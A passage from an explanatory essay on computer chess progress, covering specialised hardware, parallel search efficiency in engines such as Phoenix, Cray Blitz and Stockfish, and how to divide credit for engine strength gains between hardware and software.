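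The PC programs caught up with Deep Blue in playing strength without matching its speed. In 2004 Shredder, running on a four-processor server, searched about a hundredth as many positions a second. Hippke's 2021 processor ran Stockfish, by then a far stronger player than Deep Blue, at 78 million positions a second, still well under half of Deep Blue's speed. Faster processors helped the PC programs narrow the gap in strength, but they also needed better software to close it.

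The end of Hydra's lead is even harder to date. If the 16-processor version was 137 points ahead of Shredder in August 2004, ordinary programs would have needed a little under three years to catch it at 50 points a year. Given the uncertainty in the match result, this could have taken anywhere from a few months to six years. By the end of 2008, the top rating on the Swedish list was about 400 points higher than in 2004, so a PC program had probably passed that version of Hydra by then. Hydra kept improving and grew to 64 computers, but it played its last game in June 2006, and its sponsors later ended the project.

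Special-purpose chess chips had not reached their limit. In 1999 Hsu thought a new chip could search 30 million positions a second, and that with newer manufacturing a single chip could outpace the entire 1997 Deep Blue. But each new generation of chess chips needed its own funding, while sales in the much larger PC market funded the development of ordinary processors. Chess programmers got a faster machine every few years and could keep using the same code.

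A modern FPGA also needs modern software to compete. Barrett and Isaac's *River Chess Engine Final Report* describes an engine they built on an FPGA at MIT, with alpha-beta search, iterative deepening and quiescence search implemented in circuits. It plays at about 2200 Elo, which is roughly master level but far below Stockfish on a PC.

### Graphics cards and tensor chips

Neural networks brought specialised hardware back to the top of computer chess. A large network mostly multiplies and adds long lists of numbers, and the same operation can run on many of them at once. Graphics cards are well suited to this, and Google designed its tensor chips specifically for it. AlphaZero ran on tensor chips, and Leela uses graphics cards. Unlike Belle's circuits, this hardware contains no chess rules, so the same chips can run a different network or play a different game.

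These engines examine far fewer positions than Stockfish but do much more calculation on each. Thompson and colleagues single out AlphaZero as a program that favours evaluation over depth. Equalizing positions per second therefore doesn't make a match fair, and Steffan raised the same objection to comparing FPGA engines with PC programs by that measure. Equalizing clock speed doesn't make it fair either, because a graphics card does thousands of operations in each cycle.

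Organisers could instead give both sides hardware of equal price, equal power consumption or equal peak arithmetic speed. Which side benefits depends on the rule. Graphics cards have very high peak speeds for the simple arithmetic in a neural network, but alpha-beta search can't use most of that speed because it decides what to search next from the results so far. An equal-arithmetic rule would therefore count operations that Stockfish can't use. Under an equal-price rule, the hardware each side gets would change with the market for graphics cards, and under an equal-power rule it would change with each generation of chips.

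The choice of hardware can decide which engine wins. Leela is 208 points behind on CCRL's list for 40 moves in 15 minutes. If it gained 55 points from each doubling of speed, as the Monte Carlo engine with a fixed network did, hardware 14 times faster would close that gap. A new high-end graphics card can be that much faster than an old or cheap one.

Running both engines on the same ordinary processor avoids having to compare different hardware, but it puts Leela at a disadvantage, as in Hippke's tests at 1990s speeds. Such a match measures how well each program suits that processor. It is weak evidence of which would play better if each ran on the hardware it was designed for.

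In the 2025 forum thread with Zhukov and syzygy, Thorsten Czub asked whether using graphics cards in chess should count as a hardware or a software jump. He thought neural networks would not have made such a difference without them. Uri Blass replied that Stockfish uses no graphics card, because NNUE lets it run a network efficiently on an ordinary processor. Czub accepted this but regarded NNUE as a side effect of Leela's work on graphics cards.

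## How much strength extra processors add

Engines can search more positions by using specialised chips or many ordinary processors at once. A PC processor now has several cores, each able to run a chess search by itself, and the largest computers in engine tournaments have hundreds. With 16 cores, an engine can visit nearly 16 times as many positions a second as with one, but it doesn't play as well as it would on a single core with 16 times as much time.

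### Why alpha-beta search is hard to divide

Alpha-beta search uses the result of one branch to decide how much of the next to search. In the small tree with moves A and B, it needed only three evaluations because A's value of 3 let it skip the second reply to B.

Suppose one processor searches A while another searches B. The second processor starts before the value of A is known, so it has to evaluate both replies to B. Each processor makes two evaluations, and the search finishes in two steps instead of three. Doubling the hardware makes the search 1.5 times as fast, and one of the four evaluations is unnecessary. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2018) use the term speculative parallelism for parallel work that a serial program might never do. According to the notes, it is worth using only when there is little else to run in parallel and the work will probably be needed.

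Two ratios describe the result:

speedup = time on one processor / time on N processors

efficiency = speedup / N

In the example, the speedup is 1.5 and the efficiency is 75%. Marsland, Olafsson and Schaeffer (1984), in *Multi-Processor Game-Tree Search*, divided the loss into three parts. Search overhead is the cost of visiting extra positions, synchronization overhead is time that processors spend waiting for each other, and communication overhead is time spent sending messages. Together they make up the extra processor time:

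N × (time on N processors) / (time on one) − 1 = search + waiting + communication

They measured these losses with Schaeffer's program Phoenix, searching 24 positions to seven plies:

| | One processor | Four processors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions searched | 37.9 million | 40.2 million | 1.06 |
| Positions a second | 261 | 927 | 3.55 |
| Seconds | 145,207 | 43,342 | 3.35 times faster |

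With four processors, Phoenix searched 3.55 times as many positions a second as with one, but it had to search 1.06 times as many positions. Its effective speedup was therefore 3.55 / 1.06 = 3.35, an efficiency of 84%. The four processors used 19% more processor time in total than one. The extra positions account for 6 percentage points of that, and waiting and messages account for the other 13, most of which was waiting.

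Luck raised the average speedup. In two of the 24 test positions, four processors were more than five times as fast as one because they happened to find good moves early and so searched fewer positions. Without those two, the average speedup falls to 3.09 and the search overhead rises to 13%.

### From principal-variation splitting to Cray Blitz

Phoenix used principal-variation splitting. The principal variation is the line of best play that the previous, shallower search found. All the processors first follow this line to its end, which gives them a good value for alpha. They then work back towards the root, dividing up the other moves at each position along the line. Each processor only has to show that its move is no better than the best one so far, which takes less computation than finding the move's exact value.

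The processors in Marsland and colleagues' system exchanged new bounds and short lines of play over a network. Each could keep its own transposition table, because earlier experiments had shown that sharing one added more time in messages than it saved in searching. The main weakness was that when one move took much longer than the rest, the other processors were idle until it was finished.

The young brothers wait rule extends the idea to the rest of the tree. At any position, one processor searches the first move alone before others may help with the remaining moves, its "younger brothers". If the first move causes a cutoff, no work has been wasted on the others. If it doesn't, they probably need searching anyway. Zugzwang, one of the programs in the early self-play experiments, used an extended version of the rule and a hash table spread across its processors. Its speedup was 126 on 256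 processors, an efficiency of 49%. The processors were busy about 83% of the time, so waiting explains only part of the loss.

Robert Hyatt's dynamic tree splitting, which he developed for Cray Blitz, reduced waiting further. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Dynamic Tree Splitting*, busy processors record the state of their searches in shared memory. An idle processor looks through these records and chooses a position where it can help. The processor already working on that position then copies the board, bounds and remaining moves into a shared block, and both take moves from it.

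Hyatt's team compared three methods on a 16-processor Cray, using 24 positions from one game. "Enhanced" splitting is an intermediate version of principal-variation splitting. The last column is the speedup of dynamic splitting divided by that of the original method.

| Processors | Principal-variation splitting | Enhanced | Dynamic | Gain from better software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
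| 2 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 4.1 | 5.4 | 6.6 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 4.6 | 6.0 | 11.1 | 2.4 |

On 16 processors, efficiency rose from 29% to 69%. Dynamic splitting's speedups on individual positions ranged from 6.0 to 15.3.

The detailed data are suspicious, however. In 2002 Ron Langeveld pointed out that the search speeds rose by almost identical factors in every position. Hyatt (2002), in *Re: DTS article robert hyatt*, replied that Cray Blitz never left a processor idle, so its speed grew in step with the number of processors. He also said that a program had compiled the figures from log files.

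Constantly busy processors would explain the steady speeds but not the numbers of positions searched. In 17 of the 24 positions, the time on two processors is exactly half the time on one, rounded down to a whole second. In the same 17, the number of positions searched is 1.5% higher on two processors than on one, to within five positions out of 49 million or more. The results of parallel searches vary with small differences in timing, so these figures look calculated rather than measured. The average speedup for 16 processors may still be about right, because a later programmer reported an average of 10.1 on 16 cores with Hyatt's test positions.

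### Hundreds of processors in the 1990s

StarTech, a chess program written at MIT, ran on a 512-processor Connection Machine and tied for third place in a 1993 computer championship. All its processors shared one transposition table, and idle processors took work from busy ones. Its search did about two to three times as much work as a serial search, so even if no processor ever had to wait, it could have run at most roughly 170 to 256 times faster than a serial search.

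Its successor, \*Socrates, began as an ordinary serial program. The team converted it in May and June 1994 using Cilk, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Star Socrates*. In Cilk, programmers mark the parts of a program that may run at the same time, and a scheduler assigns them to processors. For the 1995 world championship, \*Socrates was to run on an Intel Paragon with 1,824 nodes, each with two processors, according to ICGA's *Star Socrates*. It scored 4 out of 5, but Fritz, a PC program, won the title. Five games are too few to establish much about relative strength, but the result hardly suggests that thousands of processors gave \*Socrates an overwhelming advantage.

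MIT's programmers described a parallel search by its total work, W, and its critical path, C, the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another. On P processors, the time is roughly W/P + C. An improvement can therefore help on a small machine and hurt on a large one, as these invented figures show:

| Version | Total work | Critical path | Time on 32 processors | Time on 512 processors |
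|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 2,000 seconds | 1 second | 64 seconds | 5 seconds |
| New | 1,000 seconds | 8 seconds | 39 seconds | 10 seconds |

The new version does half the work of the old one, but more of it has to happen in sequence. The new version is therefore faster on 32 processors but slower on 512, so a programmer who tested only on 32 would choose the wrong version for 512.

Deep Blue also lost much of its theoretical speed in its parallel search, which had several levels, according to Campbell and colleagues. Its 480 chips could each search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, or about 1 to 1.2 billion in total, but the whole machine searched about 200 million, or 17% to 21% of that. Its parallel efficiency was probably even lower, because a single chip would have skipped some of those positions.

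### Sharing only the hash table

Stockfish now uses a much simpler method called Lazy SMP (SMP stands for symmetric multiprocessing, in which processors share memory). Several threads, which are streams of instructions that can run on separate cores, all search the same position from the root instead of dividing the tree between them.

In the program Texel, the threads share a transposition table but keep separate tables for move ordering, as its author, Peter Österlund, explains in *Lazy SMP and "lazy cluster" experiments*. When a thread reaches a position that another has already searched, it can use the stored result instead of repeating the work. A helper thread may also finish the search before the main one. Their searches soon diverge because each thread finds different results in the table, and some may search to a different depth. The threads still duplicate a lot of work, but they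 rarely wait for each other.

Stockfish 7 switched from the young brothers wait method to Lazy SMP in January 2016, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. One participant in *Lazy SMP and "lazy cluster" experiments* noted that on the CCRL and CEGT lists, engines using Lazy SMP gained at least as much from four cores as engines using the older method. Because this compares different engines, it doesn't isolate the effect of the parallel method.

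### Three ways to measure the gain

Programmers measure the benefit of extra processors by the increase in positions searched per second, the reduction in time needed to reach a fixed depth, or the gain in playing strength. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, they usually call the first "scaling" and the second "speedup", but Stockfish's developers also use "scaling efficiency" for a ratio of Elo gains.

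For *Time to depth concerns* (2016), Bicknell ran a development version of Stockfish on a 24-core computer. It searched about 25 million positions a second on all 24 cores, compared with 1.1 million on one. But it reached a depth of 34 plies from the starting position only three to four times faster. The 24-core times ranged from about six minutes to more than 17, so a single run would have been almost useless for measuring the speedup.

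Hyatt argued that a parallel search should examine the same tree faster. Lazy SMP also examines more of the tree at each depth, which he regarded as an accidental result of wasted work. He added that a programmer who wanted a wider search could get one on a single processor. Others replied that Lazy SMP played better despite searching less deeply. A wider search helps an engine that prunes heavily, because the extra branches may contain good moves it would otherwise miss.

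Matches can settle which measure better reflects strength. In the forum thread *Stockfish 8*, participants compared extra threads with extra time and found that two cores were worth 1.91 times the time on one core, and four cores 3.52 times. One participant fitted a formula to these results and used it to predict larger machines. The predictions match Amdahl's law, a standard rule for programs in which some of the work can't run in parallel:

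speedup = N / (1 + 0.045 × (N − 1))

It gives a speedup of 6.1 on eight cores, 9.6 on 16 and 13.4 on 32, with a limit of 22 however many cores are used. For 24 cores it gives about 12. Bicknell's computer could therefore be described as 23 times faster by positions per second, three or four times by depth, or roughly 12 times by playing strength. The last figure is extrapolated from four cores and a slightly later version of the engine.

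Puzzle-solving tests give a different result, with little or no gain beyond two cores. In *Reminder*, Uski gave Stockfish 17.1 a set of tactical positions with a one-minute limit. It solved 78 with two cores and 76 with six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bicknell had seen a clear improvement from one core to two in similar tests, but almost none from two to 64. He stressed that such tests don't measure Elo.

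### Eight threads against eight times the time

Stockfish's developers ran a more direct comparison, recorded in *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games at fishtest* (2023). They measured how much the engine gained from eight threads and compared this with the gain from eight times as much time on one thread:

| Time for each side | Gain from eight threads | Gain from eight times the time | Ratio |
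|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds plus 0.1 a move | 327 | 393 | 83% |
| 60 seconds plus 0.6 a move | 179 | 218 | 82% |

In the shorter games, the developers played eight threads directly against one thread that had eight times as much time. The eight threads lost by 66 points, so the 393 in the table is the sum of 327 and 66.

The 83% is a share of the Elo gain, not efficiency in the usual sense. If each doubling of time adds the same number of points, 83% of the gain from three doublings equals about 2.5 doublings, which is an effective speedup of about 5.6 on eight threads, or 71% efficiency. Later doublings usually add fewer points, so the 66-point deficit is a larger share of a doubling and the efficiency is probably a little lower.

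Jouni Uski noted in *SMP SF Formula* that the 60-second test dates from before Stockfish used a neural network. Newer engines may gain more from extra cores. Andrew Grant, a developer of the engine Torch, wrote in *6 cores vs 1 core surprised me* (2024) that with neural networks, doubling the cores was almost as good as doubling the time. Torch's gains still shrank at high core counts, but Grant attributed part of this to the usual narrowing of Elo gaps.

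Because of that narrowing, extra cores can add few points even when an engine uses them efficiently. In March 2026 a hobbyist found that four cores added only 20 to 25 points to the top engines, compared with about 40 in 2022. More time on one core also adds few points when most games are draws, so measuring parallel efficiency requires comparing the gain from extra cores with the gain from extra time under the same conditions.

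### Stockfish on hundreds of threads

Matches on very large machines take a lot of computing time because one game occupies every core. Stockfish's developers therefore gave each side a fixed number of positions to search instead of a fixed time. They adjusted the number for the parallel version until that version played as well as a single thread. With 64 threads, it needed about twice as many positions, an efficiency of about 50%. In these games a side could search 240 million positions, plus 2.4 million for each move.

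This speedup of 32 on 64 cores is much better than the 17 predicted by the Stockfish 8 formula. But the test measures only how useful the extra positions are. It excludes any loss of speed per core, and a real 64-core computer may search fewer than 64 times as many positions a second as a single core.

Efficiency improved when the engines searched more positions, as Marsland and colleagues had found with deeper searches in 1984. Stockfish's developers used this trend to predict an efficiency of 80% or more for over 300 threads at the slow time controls of major tournaments. They rightly called this a leap of faith, since it extends the measurements to games with up to 500 billion positions searched, more than a thousand times as many as they had tested.

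As of February 2026, the TCEC tournament let engines use up to 512 threads, according to *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* (2026). Stockfish had removed its limit of 1,024 threads in 2025. Running more threads also requires larger hash tables. For games of 60 seconds a side, Stockfish's FAQ recommends 64 megabytes for one thread and 512 for eight.

On large computers, an engine's speed also depends on where its data is stored in memory. Each group of cores has its own nearby memory and takes longer to reach memory attached to another group. Stockfish 17 began to take this into account when placing data, which made it up to 2.8 times faster on some computers with more than 100 cores.

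In December 2025 the developers let threads share more of what they learn. Stockfish keeps a correction history, a table of adjustments to its evaluations based on what the search has found in similar positions. Previously each thread had its own. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251223-2042* (2025) records the results of sharing it. The Elo gains and 95% margins below come from the results of paired games:

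| Threads | Time for each side | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 seconds plus 0.1 a move | 0.7 ± 1.2 |
| 8 | 5 seconds plus 0.05 | 2.2 ± 1.4 |
| 8 | 20 seconds plus 0.2 | 3.6 ± 1.9 |
| 64 | 10 seconds plus 0.1 | 5.3 ± 2.3 |
| 64 | 60 seconds plus 0.6 | 4.9 ± 2.1 |
| 256 | 5 seconds plus 0.05 | 11.3 ± 3.5 |

On one thread, the change made no measurable difference, as expected with no other thread to share with. The gain on 256 threads may be overstated because the test stopped early, but the trend is clear.

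Sharing one table across the whole machine would have cut the search speed by 40% on 256 threads. The developers gave each memory group its own table instead, which reduced the loss to 6%. In January 2026 they also took account of the processor's caches, its small stores of fast memory. In an extreme case reported in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260110-1446* (2026), this made the search a quarter faster on one server processor, raising it from 183 million to 229 million positions a second.

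Positions per second can also be a misleading measure of strength. In June 2026 the developers made threads share another table, which records how well moves have worked after particular earlier moves. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260614-0758* (2026) reports that the change made Stockfish 4% to 6% slower on machines running 256 to 280 threads. Yet Stockfish gained about 2.5 to 6 points in tests with 8 to 64 threads. Those tests didn't include the larger machines on which the slowdown was measured.

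### Counting cores as hardware

Adding cores improves a computer's effective speed at chess less than proportionally. At 50% efficiency, 64 times as many cores are equivalent to 32 times the computing power, or five doublings instead of six. The gain is smaller if each core slows down when all of them are busy. Estimates of hardware progress based on total positions per second therefore overstate hardware's contribution.

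Hippke compared a four-core processor from 2013 with a 16-core processor from 2021, which searched about eight times as many positions a second. By the Stockfish 8 formula, moving from four cores to 16 is worth a factor of 2.7 rather than 4. This reduces the eightfold improvement to about 5.4-fold, or 2.4 doublings instead of three. With five doublings from software, hardware's share falls from 38% to about a third. The adjustment is only approximate because the formula may not suit either of the Stockfish versions he used.

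Better parallel search is a software gain, but its size depends on the hardware. By Hyatt's figures, replacing principal-variation splitting with dynamic splitting made the search 2.4 times as fast on 16 processors, 1.1 times as fast on two and no faster on one. This is a clear example of the adaptation that Christiano described. Such gains count in a match on a 16-core PC but not in a rating list that compares engines on a single core.

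## Why the two contributions cannot be cleanly separated

A better parallel search helps a great deal on 16 processors and not at all on one, so neither the program nor the computer can take all the credit for it. The same difficulty affects any attempt to divide up the progress of chess engines. Suppose a tester runs an old engine and a new one, each on an old computer and a new one, and gets these invented ratings:

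| | Old computer | New computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old engine | 2000 | 2300 |
| New engine | 2400 | 3000 |

The total gain, from the old engine on the old computer to the new engine on the new one, is 1,000 points. Hardware's share of it depends on which change comes first:

| Order | Hardware | Software | Hardware share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New computer first | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| New engine first | 600 | 400 | 60% |
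| Average of the two | 450 | 550 | 45% |

The new computer alone adds 300 points and the new engine alone adds 400, but together they add 1,000. The extra 300 points appear only when both are present, so anyone who adds the changes one at a time will credit those points to whichever change comes second.

### Averaging the orders

The average in the last row is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among its contributors. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used it to divide progress in image recognition among algorithms, computing power and training data, which meant averaging over six possible orders. They note that it is the only rule with a particular combination of desirable properties, such as treating all contributors alike and giving shares that add up to the total.

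Those properties make the Shapley value a sensible convention, but the ratings don't determine how to divide the 300 shared points. An analyst could equally well report them as a third category instead of splitting them in half. The result also depends on the unit. On the Bradley-Terry scale, where 400 Elo points multiply a player's strength by ten, hardware's share of the same hypothetical gain is 1% if the computer changes first and 97% if the engine does, which averages to 49%.

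With two contributors, the averaged shares differ by exactly the rating gap between the old engine on the new computer and the new engine on the old one, which is 100 points in the example. A single match between the two therefore shows whether hardware or software gets the larger share. In *Hardware vs Software*, Blass cited two such results from the Swedish list. Rybka 3, on a single 1.2 GHz processor, scored 20–19 against Deep Shredder 11 and 20–20 against Zappa Mexico II, which both ran on a four-core 2.4 GHz PC. Level scores imply an equal split, though 40 games leave an error of up to about 100 points either way. Blass added that both opponents were clearly stronger than Fruit, the leading single-processor engine of 2005. Software's share would therefore be more than half if measured from Fruit.

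The two gains can also overlap, so that together they add less than the sum of their separate effects. *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?* (VandeWettering, 2014) describes Hyatt's comparison of the 1995 and 2010 versions of Crafty. On the same hardware, the newer version was 360 points stronger. Hyatt also found that doubling the speed was worth about 80 points, so a thousandfold increase, or ten doublings, would add about 800. He doubted that the combined gain was really some 1,100 points, but thought the ratio of roughly two to one in favour of hardware would probably hold.

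Hyatt's two measurements could both be accurate and still support different ratios of hardware to software gains. Suppose the true total gain was 900 points. If software added 360 of them on the modern computer, hardware had already added 540 to the older version, or 60% of the total. If the faster computer added 800 points to the newer version, software had already added only 100 on the old computer, and hardware's share is 89%.

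### Software as a multiplier of computing power

A simple model shows when a clean split is possible. Let C be the computing power an engine uses, and let f(C) be the rating an old engine reaches with it. If a new engine plays as well as the old one would with a times as much computing, its rating is

E = f(aC)

The multiplier a is the compute-equivalent gain, and researchers call aC effective compute. For the old engine, a is 1.

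If a is the same at every speed, the hardware and software contributions can be separated cleanly when both are measured in computing power. By Hippke's figures for Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13, hardware supplied three doublings and software the equivalent of five, so hardware's share is 38% whichever is counted first.

In Elo points, the order still matters, because f flattens as computing power grows. Suppose the first doubling adds 100 points, the next 90, and so on down to 30 for the eighth:

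| Order | Hardware | Software | Hardware share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware first | 270 | 250 | 52% |
| Software first | 120 | 400 | 23% |
| Average of the two | 195 | 325 | 38% |

The average matches the share in doublings because each doubling here adds ten points less than the one before. If the gains shrank less regularly, the two figures would differ.

If the multiplier a is constant and f flattens, the new engine always gains fewer points from a faster computer than the old one does, because it is already further along the curve. In the invented ratings at the start of this section, the new computer instead adds 600 points to the new engine and only 300 to the old one. A flattening f can produce that pattern only if a grows with C, the adaptation Christiano described.

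Once a grows, the split also fails in units of computing power. Suppose the new computer is 100 times faster, and the new engine's multiplier is 100 on the old computer and 10,000 on the new one. To match the new engine on the new computer, the old engine would need a million times its original computing power, or six factors of ten. Hardware supplies two of these factors if the computer changes first and four if the engine changes first, and software supplies the rest. Hardware's share is therefore a third or two-thirds, and no choice of f determines which share is correct.

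### Evidence that the multiplier grows

*Rethinking LLM Advancement*, by Sanderson and colleagues (2025), calls an improvement compute-dependent if it helps little or even does harm with a baseline amount of computing power but helps a lot with more. Some of Stockfish's tuned values fit this description, since they did badly in short games but developers adopted them for long ones.

If better software multiplies a whole engine's effective computing power by a constant, it shifts the curve of rating against the logarithm of computing power sideways without changing its shape, so a change in shape would rule out a constant multiplier. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) draws a similar distinction for language models, between innovations that shift the line relating capability to computing and those that make it steeper.

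In November 2025 Kominek published curves of this kind for five versions of Stockfish. Each searched a fixed number of positions per move, which Kominek doubled repeatedly. The games started from the Chess324 set of shuffled positions. The steepest part of each curve gives these figures:

| Stockfish version | Largest gain from one doubling |
|---|---|
| 1.31 | 100 |
| 2.11 | 119 |
| 5 | 150 |
| 11 | 229 |
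| 16 | 319 |

A constant multiplier would give the same figure in every row. The work per position changed by a factor of about two between versions, but that alone would only move a curve sideways. The older versions might have steeper stretches at speeds below those Kominek tested, and games among versions of one engine tend to exaggerate differences. Still, only a large error would produce a threefold rise.

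A new engine can gain fewer Elo points than an old one from a faster computer even while its multiplier grows. Newer versions of Stockfish gain less than older ones from extra time at ordinary speeds. Stockfish 16 made its largest gains when it searched very few positions. At higher speeds it is close to the top of its curve, where most games are draws and Elo gains are small for any engine.

### Memory, depth and new instructions

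Memory is the most obvious example of hardware making better software possible. Don Dailey, a programmer in the 2008–09 thread, considered hash tables a big advance that had to wait until computers had enough memory, and asked whether hardware or software deserved the credit. Another participant replied "Neither!" and called it a synergistic effect. Ed Schröder, who programmed the 8-bit Mephisto Nigel Short, thought its 8 kilobytes of working memory might have room for a tiny hash table covering the first three plies.

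Some newer techniques can work with less memory than they usually use. One programmer reported in 2025 that he had barely fitted an NNUE network into 320 kilobytes, compared with about 20 megabytes for Stockfish 12's. Zhukov pointed to ice4, an engine that fits in 4,096 bytes and has a CCRL rating of 3151, though that figure is the size of the program, which may use far more working memory when it runs on a modern PC.

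How much pruning helps depends on how deeply the engine searches. Schröder listed late move reductions, futility pruning and null-move pruning among the techniques missing from his 8-bit program, and guessed that together they would add about 100 points. He expected no more because these techniques help most in deep searches, and the machine examined only 500 to 600 positions a second. Blass guessed that the gain would be at least 200 points, since modern knowledge would also improve the evaluation.

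Schröder's objection may be too strong. At 550 positions a second, a three-minute search covers about 100,000 positions, and Stockfish searched only 187,000 a move when it beat Fruit at time odds of 1,000 to 1. Modern pruning clearly works at that scale. The greater obstacle is that Stockfish does far more work on each position than a 5 MHz chip could do at 550 positions a second.

A test by Laskos supports the same conclusion. In the thread *harware vs software advances*, Matthew Hull had suggested that advanced techniques would lose their advantage on slow enough computers. Laskos played 3,200 games between Houdini 1.5 and Deep Shredder 9 at a twentieth of a second per move, with one megabyte of hash table. He considered this roughly equivalent to normal games on a computer 12 to 14 years old. Houdini led by 546 points, with a margin of error of 25. Hull meant computers from 1995 or earlier,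 so the result doesn't rule out his idea, but it suggests that modern techniques would already have helped at the speeds of the late 1990s.

Hull also objected that Shredder was not written for modern processors, so running it unchanged understated what the hardware could do. New instructions and 64-bit arithmetic help only programs that use them. After another participant listed gains from better compilers, 64-bit code and an instruction for counting bits, Laskos allowed for a speed-up of 80% over ten years. He estimated that this was worth about 70 points and lowered his estimate of software progress from 60 points a year to 55. A compiler is software, but part of its benefit comes from instructions that older processors lacked, so even this small correction cannot be assigned cleanly to either hardware or software.

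Hyatt's favourite example of progress through hardware also depended partly on software. He moved his program to a Cray supercomputer in 1981 and won the world computer championship in 1983, and he credited the win entirely to the machine, not to any breakthrough in programming. But in the same account he explained that the program used the Cray's 64-bit words and its vector instructions, which apply one operation to many numbers at once. A program written for another mainframe would have gained less from the move.

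Endgame tables depend on storage. *Useful data*, a page of the Stockfish project's test results, reports how much they helped a development version of Stockfish 10. In games of ten seconds a side, tables for positions with up to four pieces added nothing, those with up to five added 9 points, and those with up to six added 20. In games of 60 seconds, the six-piece tables added 11. They take up 149 gigabytes, according to *Stockfish github has nice syzygy test* (2020), far more than a PC of the 1990s could store. The gain requires a method for calculating the tables, a computer to do the calculation, and a disk large enough to hold the result.

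### Computing spent before the game

A match on equal hardware equalizes only the computing that the engines use during the game, but an engine may also have used a great deal in training. The engine in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) began with random values and learned by playing itself for two and a half days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. It completed 3.25 million games, using an estimated 100 billion search simulations. The finished network reached a rating of 3,251, on a scale based on Stockfish 13, with 100,000 simulations a move. The training simulations, which a match record would not include, therefore equal about a million moves' worth at that setting.

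Stockfish's strength also depends on this kind of computing, which is used to train its network, tune it automatically and play millions of test games. Kominek described the volunteers' machines as effectively a supercomputer cluster that builds a program for laptops and phones. Christiano wanted to exclude any such computing that the earlier programmers could not have afforded.

Adding development computing as a third factor expands the table from four combinations to eight, because the programming ideas, the computers used for development and the computers used for play can each be old or new. Four of the eight need engines that don't exist. Two need an engine with modern ideas that were developed and tested only on old computers, and the other two need an old engine improved with modern computers but no modern ideas. Syzygy's proposal to take the best engine of the 8-bit era and tune all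 its settings would supply the second kind. The first kind is harder to produce because programmers already know which ideas passed millions of test games.

### The TalkChess dispute

In an October 2025 debate on the chess forum TalkChess, Czub, who admired the programmers of the 8-bit era, proposed a strict criterion. If a modern technique doesn't fit into 64 kilobytes of program storage and 8 kilobytes of working memory, it may be hardware progress rather than software progress. Christopher Whittington, who had written engines for 8-bit machines, made a more moderate case. He argued that most of the progress was "hardware enabled", because programmers could not physically have done it earlier. His examples were neural networks and large move-ordering tables, which need memory, and the knowledge of a position that Stockfish builds up in the first milliseconds of a fast search.

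Ronald de Man, posting as Syzygy, replied that Stockfish from before the neural network would run perfectly well on a 2005 PC and beat the best engines of that time even at odds of 1,000 to 1. His own PC in 2005 had 2 gigabytes of memory, and he thought a quarter of that would be more than enough. He also argued that Czub's criterion would imply there had been no software progress since 1948, because programmers in the 1980s had powerful machines compared with Alan Turing in 1948.

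The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggested. Whittington accepted that comparisons with 8-bit chips made little sense. He had earlier proposed a fairer test, in which Stockfish would use its hand-written evaluation, 64 kilobytes of memory and the speed of an 8 MHz processor, though its programmers could tune it on modern computers. He still expected Stockfish to win. Syzygy accepted that hardware had made the software gains possible, because programmers could use the internet and play many fast test games. He did not think today's programmers were more talented than their predecessors.

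Several of the disputed points are factual. One is whether a 2020 Stockfish without a network can beat the engines of 2005 on their own hardware, and the match against Fruit strongly suggests that it can. Whittington's test would show how much of Stockfish's advantage remains with very little memory. The value of modern techniques on an 8-bit machine can also be measured, but so far the only figures are guesses of 100 and 200 points.

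Whether hardware deserves credit for software it made possible depends on what "contribution" means. One definition credits each factor with the gain that would be lost without it. In the invented ratings at the start of this section, the gain falls from 1,000 points to 400 without the new computer, so hardware gets 600. Without the new engine it falls to 300, so software gets 700. The credits add up to 1,300 points, more than the whole gain. Whittington's claim that most of the progress needed better hardware and syzygy's claim that most of it needed better software could therefore both be true.

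Matovic called the relationship between hardware and software co-evolution. Kominek saw merit on both sides and described the relationship as a causal loop that nobody can fully unwind, but added that software has improved dramatically regardless of the cause.

### Questions that have definite answers

A question about progress has a definite answer if it specifies what stays the same:

| Question | What stays the same | Example |
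|---|---|---|
| How much stronger is the new engine? | Computer, time and openings | Stockfish 12 gained 174 points over version 11 in five-second games |
| How much does a faster computer help? | Engine and opponent | Eight times the computing added 189 points to Stockfish 3 |
| How much less computing does a given strength need? | Level of play | Stockfish 17 needs at most a sixth of version 14's time |

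According to Stockfish's announcement of version 17, users can get the same quality of analysis at least six times faster. This figure doesn't depend on an Elo scale or on dividing credit between hardware and software, and it is probably the most useful one for someone deciding whether to upgrade.

The time needed to reach a given strength can also reflect both kinds of progress. Uski's *Software vs hardware* quotes VandeVondele's estimate that, for analysis of similar strength, Stockfish 2 on a top 2010 processor would need more than 4,000 times as long as Stockfish 14.1 or later on a top 2022 processor. Processors had become about ten times faster, which leaves a factor of at least 400 for software. Measured in doublings, hardware then accounts for at most 28% of the gain. The tenfold figure comes from a general benchmark and may not match the speed-up in chess.

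An estimate of the hardware and software contributions applies only to the chosen level of play. In Kominek's tests of Stockfish 1.9.1 and 17.1, the software factor was far larger at the higher level.

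## What Stockfish's testing records say about research effort

Comparisons between old and new engines measure how much software has improved, but not how much research the improvement took. If programmers doubled their effort, engines might improve twice as fast or hardly any faster. Chess offers unusually good data on this question because Stockfish's developers test their changes on Fishtest, which keeps public records. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) used those records in *Estimating Idea Production* to estimate how strongly progress responds to research effort.

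### Research input and diminishing returns

They started from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe productivity growth:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is the efficiency of the software, I is the research input at a given time, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ describes the effect of adding more research at once. If λ is 1, doubling the input doubles the growth rate of efficiency. If it is lower, some of the extra effort is wasted, for example because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder progress becomes as the software improves. If β is 1, doubling efficiency halves the growth rate that the same input produces.

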